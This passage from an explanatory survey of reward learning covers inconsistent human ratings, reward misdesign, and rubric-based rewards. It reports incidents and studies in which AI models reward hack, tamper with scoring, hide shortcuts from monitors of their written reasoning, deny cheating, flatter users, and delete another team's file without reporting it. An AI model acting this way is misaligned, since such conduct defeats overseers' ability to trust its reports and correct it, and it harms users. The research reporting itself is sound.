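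In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different ratings to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified these cases by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
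| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

PluriHarms studied the effect of wording on harm ratings. Two prompts used different technical terms to ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One person gave the first a harm rating of 100 and the second a rating of 0.

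### What the ratings can establish

The figures of 20 and 36 percent probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other pairs, the rater may have given one answer a higher score because it was better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a broader count in the paper's appendix, with the same threshold for similar prompts, 55 percent of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent.

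The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from people who agreed and rated that prompt more than 15 points higher. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29 percent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

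The share of inconsistent pairs also depends on the 15-point threshold, which the researchers chose because it is close to one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings. In a wider sample from PluriHarms, this threshold makes 37 percent of pairs inconsistent. If a difference has to be at least twice the rater's own standard deviation to count as inconsistent, the share falls to 15 percent.

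The ratings in all 44 classified cases differed by at least 15 points, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the inconsistent cases examined. That percentage does not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also could not observe what the raters were thinking. They identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk in that category. The person who gave a greeting three different scores might instead have misunderstood the scale.

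Ghafouri and colleagues argue that missing opinions, or non-attitudes, are a particular problem for judgements about values. However, none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks counted as a non-attitude. Most were constructed preferences, which still contain some information about what people care about.

Dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater, the researchers compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The half of raters with less variation within themes gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and compared panels drawn from this more consistent half with panels drawn from the whole group.

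Prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a mild prompt 20 and a graphic one 90 counts as less consistent than someone who gives both 90, but may be judging more carefully. Panels from the less consistent half also reversed the verdicts on 11 prompts, against 17 for the more consistent half, according to the appendix. A random half of the raters would probably have reversed some too. The analysis shows that harm verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but not that the excluded people lacked opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

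### Better noise models or more data

Researchers could treat all this as noise, which they already know how to model, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is sometimes enough. If a person chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But a person who always clicks on the left-hand answer would produce the same figure if A appeared on the left three quarters of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single noise model would treat these cases alike, although only the first contains information about what the person wants.

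Collecting more data averages out inconsistencies only when they go about equally in both directions. Two pairs of prompts judged equivalent in PluriHarms illustrate this. In a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22 percent of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences went in both directions and the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24 percent of raters differed by that much, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding raters would make the estimate of that 15-point gap more precise but wouldn't remove the gap. The gap might also reflect a real difference in danger, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

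Wu's experiments with reward models partly support this reply. Random label errors move the odds between two answers closer to even, but the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap in reward between the two answers shrank faster. It halved when about 16 percent of labels were wrong for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal.

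Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People are likely to be least certain about close pairs, but the test was harsh, because raters who picked at random would reverse only about half the labels. When Wu made half of all labels wrong, which left no information about preferences in them, the reward model's scores still rose with the length of an answer, with a correlation of 0.39.

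Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for the inconsistency, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so developers can't solve the problem by screening out a particular group. The researchers suggest showing each rater about 5 percent of the items twice, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

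### Teaching people how to judge

Developers can also try to make people's judgements fit the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to compare clips of it. The researchers tried to steer people toward judging the clips either by return (the points earned) or by regret (the shortfall from the best possible play).

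| Change | People per group | Shift toward return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game and test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Showing participants the numbers worked, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. This method isn't practical, because a developer would already have to know the reward to calculate them. Teaching people worked well within one game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out when they also had to learn a second game. In the second game, untrained people already relied on regret more than trained people relied on return, which left less room for training to shift their judgments.

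The researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game with random events, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third standard, but this wording significantly shifted people toward regret instead. Small changes in wording can therefore affect the data in ways designers don't expect.

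The learned reward usually improved when people's answers fit the learner's assumptions more closely, but not always. People trained to judge by return followed that rule closely, yet a learner that assumed return did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because judgements by return do not always determine which behaviour is best.

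They describe their methods as changing how people express their preferences, without changing the preferences themselves. This is plausible in their game, where everyone had learned the same scoring rules, but the distinction is harder to maintain in ordinary use. In the earlier example of two cars, someone trained to judge by return would favour the one about to hit a wall. A learner can use that judgement if it treats it as a report of points so far, but the judgement doesn't show what the person wants to happen.

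Training could also make people with no opinion answer consistently. They would then pass the repeat tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, but by applying a rule they had learned. Some raters adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were teaching an AI system set aside their own judgements to instil the norms they wanted it to follow.

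One way to use these effects openly is to collect judgements by both standards. In the researchers' lottery example, judgements by return show that winning is better than losing, while judgements by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Experts who write the reward themselves

Experts can write the reward directly instead of using raters, but they often design it by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial and error was used in all eight publications whose authors described their design process.

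Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train an agent in a small grid world, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Giving 1 point whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Almost all the experts chose a more complicated reward, and 53 percent submitted one that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid.

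One expert chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number seems reasonable as a grade for its situation. But an agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 points per step, while one that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty and losing a point per step until it gets back. The best strategy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Of the experts, 83 percent graded situations one by one in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. They all had an exact statement of the goal, so the mistakes came from turning it into numbers.

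Many experts also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to work with one algorithm or its settings at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues retested every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts in this analysis, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. In one case, agents trained with the discarded reward had about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with about 1,000 for the final reward.

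This is a lenient test for overfitting. The experts tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice had to pass about nine comparisons. A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent performed after training on them, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards the experts had written, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. All these results come from one simple task, and most of the experts were students. Still, the results suggest that developers may need to retest a reward that worked well with one algorithm when they change the algorithm or its settings.

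## What has been seen in deployed and frontier models

The experts in that grid world wrote reward functions that failed to capture their goal, even though the goal was exact. Chatbot developers often reward qualities that nobody can state exactly, such as a playful style, and they occasionally publish accounts of what a model learned instead.

### Goblins

OpenAI let users choose ChatGPT's personality. One option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be a playful and wise mentor, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how that reward led the models to fill their answers with metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

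In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Use of the words rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced the source to ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

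Some of these mentions could have come from the Nerdy instructions rather than from training. OpenAI therefore took answers the model wrote during training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher.

OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later models to imitate, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the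 reward and filtered the training data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to limit mentions of these creatures.

Every individual score could have been right. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a grader that sees one answer at a time can't tell when goblins appear in too many of them. The feedback established that a goblin was playful, but not how often the models should mention one. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model supplied the scores, so it is unclear whose preferences the models learned. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation.

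### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up can mean an answer was useful or just pleasant to hear, and OpenAI acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

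The usual evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial had the same weakness as the reward, since it also measured what users liked. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its launch checks and released the update. The evidence about the cause is weaker than for the goblins. OpenAI combined several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, and did not say how much the ratings contributed.

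### Silent shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. According to figures from Google's safety report on Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

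If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The 61 percent drop therefore greatly overstates any improvement, because it measures what the model said rather than how often it hacked.

A model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Training favoured the second, because a model that took a shortcut silently could still collect the reward for completing the task. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Google cites this episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

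### Models that can say what the user wants

An under-specified training signal plausibly explains these three behaviours, but it explains them less well when a model can state the goal correctly but ignores it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, gave OpenAI's o3 model programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. Its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, describes how the model sometimes tampered with the scoring or found a stored answer instead of doing the work. o3 did this in 0.7 percent of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task from another collection, RE-Bench. Overall, hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on the first collection. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks may also have been harder.

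METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, which had no general knowledge of what its designers wanted. The contrast doesn't hold for every task, because on some, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user intended.

METR also tried to make the request clearer. It took a task about making a program run faster, added one of four instructions, and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to hack. The fourth version presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 planned a hack in 14 of the 20 runs. METR concedes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 probably noticed this. The samples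 were also so small that 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 48 to 85 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

METR attributes this behaviour to its tests being more like the settings in which developers train models to get high scores than those in which they train models to follow instructions. If so, o3 could identify the intended goal but had not learned to pursue it in this kind of task, and explaining the goal again would help little. Loose feedback during training may still be at fault, since a scorer that could not tell a hack from a solution would have rewarded both. In its research on AI agents, Anthropic (2026) similarly distinguishes models that fail to recognise a harm from models that recognise it and act anyway.

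A model's later account of its behaviour is weak evidence of what it knew at the time. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Their denials don't prove that they misunderstood the task, and o3's admissions don't prove that it had the user's intention in mind when it planned.

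### Telling a model not to cheat

Explicit instructions have worked better in later tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges that required finding a hidden piece of text. Without any instruction about cheating, models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1 percent. The strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

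Some of that drop probably came from clearing up an ambiguity. A model that hasn't been told to stay off the internet may consider searching for published solutions legitimate research. When Kouremetis ruled this out, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure, which is harder to mistake for legitimate work. But the strictest instruction also threatened a penalty, so it may have worked by making cheating seem less worthwhile rather than by clarifying the goal.

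According to Kouremetis, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under that instruction, and four models cheated more because of it. Each model tried each challenge once per instruction, so one more case of cheating raises a model's rate by about four percentage points, and some of these increases could be due to chance.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that have no honest solution:

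| Model and type of task | Hacked without the instruction | Hacked when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction helped Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6, which hacked more often with the instruction than without it when operating a computer. This difference suggests that missing information was not the whole problem. The effect of a clear instruction seems to depend on whether training has taught the model to act on it.

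Models can also fail to learn what is wanted from clear verdicts on earlier work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see what their teammates had submitted. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. That wording is loose enough to excuse some of them. But in experiments that changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly all agents copied it when it was marked as accepted, and most still copied it when it was marked as rejected. The label made some difference, but the example of a cheat influenced most agents more than its rejection did.

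### What training contributes

A more direct test of METR's explanation is to compare models before and after the training METR suspects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developers made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on automatically checked mathematics and programming problems, and sometimes on other tasks.

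The researchers placed the models in eight situations where cheating scored well. In one, a customer service agent had to send customers a link for rating the conversation, and could improve its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, the model had to complete a list of tasks, such as summarising articles, but the file for one task was empty. The model had information that the check covered only the answer's format, so an invented summary would pass. These requests were fairly clear, since people who ask for a summary almost never want an invented one.

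The second model in every pair cheated more often than the first, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding situations and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability, because the first models struggled with the more complicated tasks and had fewer chances to cheat. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other trained models, so that comparison probably understates the effect.

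Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models could reason before acting. All six models in this test cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, whereas more reasoning should have reduced cheating if it came from misreading the request. The difference was within the margin of error for three of the models, and every model had at least one situation where the pattern reversed.

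None of this establishes that the training rewards were faulty. The models may have found hacks that their training rewarded, or they may have learned to pursue high scores while solving problems legitimately. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention one case where the developer has given an explanation. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to write code that handled only particular cases at least partly because its training had rewarded such code.

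### Current rates of cheating

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the figures for the Claude models and for the two models with the highest rates.

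| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so vague requests can't by themselves explain a range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent. The differences must come mostly from the models, and the gap between Google's own models suggests that a developer can change the rate a great deal. The figures aren't enough to establish how. A low rate could result from training rewards that were harder to exploit, more training in following instructions, or the model recognising that it is being tested. Differences of a point or less at the top of the table are based on very few runs.

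The scenarios may also mix cheating with misunderstanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A careful person would have checked first, but the instruction to "free up space" leaves unclear whose files may be deleted.

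Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of the same kind of cybersecurity challenge, one of which found cheating in 0.3 percent of its records and another in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. The audits used different models and detection methods. METR compared two detection methods on an older model, one that looked for suspiciously high scores and one that used an AI monitor. Both methods found the same two hacks, but the monitor also found two others and the score check one other. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect automatically when a model uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for any others that a model discovers.

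### Which cases become public

People noticed the model's overuse of "goblin" because the word is odd and easy to count. The same process could have made a model slightly overconfident or slightly biased toward one side of an argument, and no employee would have thought to search for that. Public cases therefore overrepresent behaviour that is strange or annoying.

Users' complaints have the same bias. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving from sites popular with programmers. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as flattery or similar behaviour. We can't use the reports to work out how often these behaviours occur, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Flattery is probably undercounted, because people who enjoy it have no reason to complain.

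Developers hold most of the data needed to establish what causes these behaviors, including the rewards, the models' answers during training and earlier versions of each model. Outsiders get access on the developer's terms. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran METR's detector on 2,752 of METR's own past queries to o3 and sent back the 15 that looked most suspicious, along with 10 chosen at random. METR could confirm that the detector had found reasoning about hacks, but could not examine how o3 had learned the hacks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

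Even with full access to the known failures, nobody could say how often a vague reward produces unintended behavior, because that also requires knowing how often such rewards work. A developer who rewards a model for being playful, and gets a model that is playful in the right amount, has nothing to investigate and seldom publishes an account of it.

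## Trials of written criteria

Developers now use rubrics, also called checklists, to train models on many tasks that have no checkable answer. OpenAI's models might never have started mentioning goblins so often if the reward for playfulness had come from a rubric that included "mentions imaginary creatures only when the topic calls for them". But somebody would have had to think of that item before the problem appeared.

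One argument for written criteria is that an AI judge giving a single overall mark has to decide which qualities count. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, asked a large Qwen model to grade Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?". It gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. When asked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was a complete and accurate translation, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a question can direct a judge's attention.

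Rubrics can also add detail where exact checks exist. A right-or-wrong mark on a mathematics problem does not show how good the reasoning was. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that got better results by combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions than by using either alone.

### From a list to a reward

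Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual method. A language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, a judge model marks each item as met or not met, and a weighted average turns the marks into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave 0.9 to "pitfall" items, which are about avoiding a common mistake.

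Suppose a user pastes in the message "Sam, send me the report by noon on Friday" and asks a chatbot to "make this email warmer". A rubric might have four items:

| Item | Weight | Email left unchanged | Friendly, but drops the deadline | Friendly, with the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the request and the deadline | 1.0 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Avoids gushing | 0.9 | Met | Met | Met |
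| Thanks Sam | 0.7 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Opens with a friendly greeting | 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The rubric requires the warmer email to keep the deadline, which a rater who liked the new tone might have overlooked. It leaves out whether Sam is a friend, a client or the user's boss. It doesn't require the thanks to be sincere or limit the email's length, so an email that praises Sam for work Sam never did would get full marks, as would one that runs to five paragraphs. If the user only wanted to sound less curt, the item about thanks is wrong.

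The table also shows that combining item scores lets an email make up for its main fault with easier items. An email that does nothing the user asked for and one that omits the deadline both score 0.66. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this compensation as a source of reward hacking, and considers grouping items that must all hold before any of them counts. If the deadline and the thanks counted only together, the two emails would score 0.31 and 0.41.

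In a higher-stakes medical example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 over the first four hours, to avoid overcorrection. Stating the safer dose is one of two essential items in the seven-item rubric. With the weights above, an answer that met every other item but gave the wrong dose would still score 81 percent.

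### The first trials

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, and another copy on a similar number of science questions. Stronger models wrote the rubrics using reference answers. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini marked them, and GRPO updated the policy.

Training with rubrics worked better than training on a plain 1-to-10 mark. The relative gain was up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, and this mark replaced the weighted average as the reward. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "is concise".

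In a further experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 conversations they had held back:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark | 23.9% |
| Overall mark from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

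Compared with an overall mark, a rubric alone raised the score by 8.1 points, about as much as a reference answer did, and using both raised it by 12. Much of the benefit therefore depends on having a good answer to start from, and a request for a warmer email doesn't come with one.

Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls may have been too vague to be useful, since predicting how a model will fail often takes human expertise. An AI-written rubric can repeat mistakes in the question. One science question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

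Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 real requests. For each request, they had small models write answers of varying quality, then asked a larger model to list the ways those answers could go wrong as yes-or-no questions. The judge scored each item 25 times, and they averaged the scores. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they added a short program. They then kept the 40 percent of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO.

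| Test | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure how often it wins comparisons on general requests. Only the checklist improved all five scores. The comparison with the same judge is the most informative because its prompt was nearly the same and mainly lacked the checklist. The gain on IFEval is small enough to be noise, and Skywork did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval.

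Skywork is also better than the checklist at predicting which answer people prefer, especially on safety, where it was right 93 percent of the time and the checklist 71 percent. Training with the checklist still gave better results on instruction following, which fits the earlier finding by Razin and colleagues that training with an accurate reward model can be slow.

In early experiments with these checklists, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding the same item to every checklist, with the highest possible weight. It requires an answer to address the request directly and to suit the context, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality", so part of the score again depends on an overall impression.

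### Errors by the judge

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to mark answers during training and to grade their main HealthBench test. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its test score would have risen even if its answers had not improved. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that benchmark's questions have fixed answers.

Several of the same researchers later measured the problem directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. Three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated

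$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that all three models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

An item is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous check.

| Subject | GPT-4o-mini, start to end of training | GPT-OSS-120B, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

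By the end of training with the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent progress was false. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The weaker judge's most common error, about a third of the total, was to credit an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

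Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using three more judges. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the three models' scores peaked. This measure can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it tracks only how much of the rubric the policy has learned.

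### Omissions from the rubric

A second problem remained after medical training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, in which items that reward including something carried 90 percent of the weight, while items that check for truth or penalise unwanted content carried less than 9 percent. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" items that the policy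 met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share of other items it met fell slightly. This matches the theorem about omitted attributes, although the data show only that these changes happened together.

The judges without a rubric could be wrong, since they too are language models and some recent reward models favour short answers. No human raters compared the two sets of answers, and a thorough medical answer might be worth its length. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, because the answers also contained more incorrect claims. The finding casts some doubt on the earlier successes too, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics is for including content, so a model could raise its score there partly by saying more.

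Researchers have since proposed several repairs:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training starts.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's mistakes to revise the items and their weights during training, while keeping the original requirements.

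Leaving out rubric items at random may keep a policy from overfitting to the rubric, but it can't add a quality that nobody listed. Revising the rubric can add one if the reviser notices the fault. In the email example, someone would have to recognise that the praise was invented.

### Rules for everything a model does

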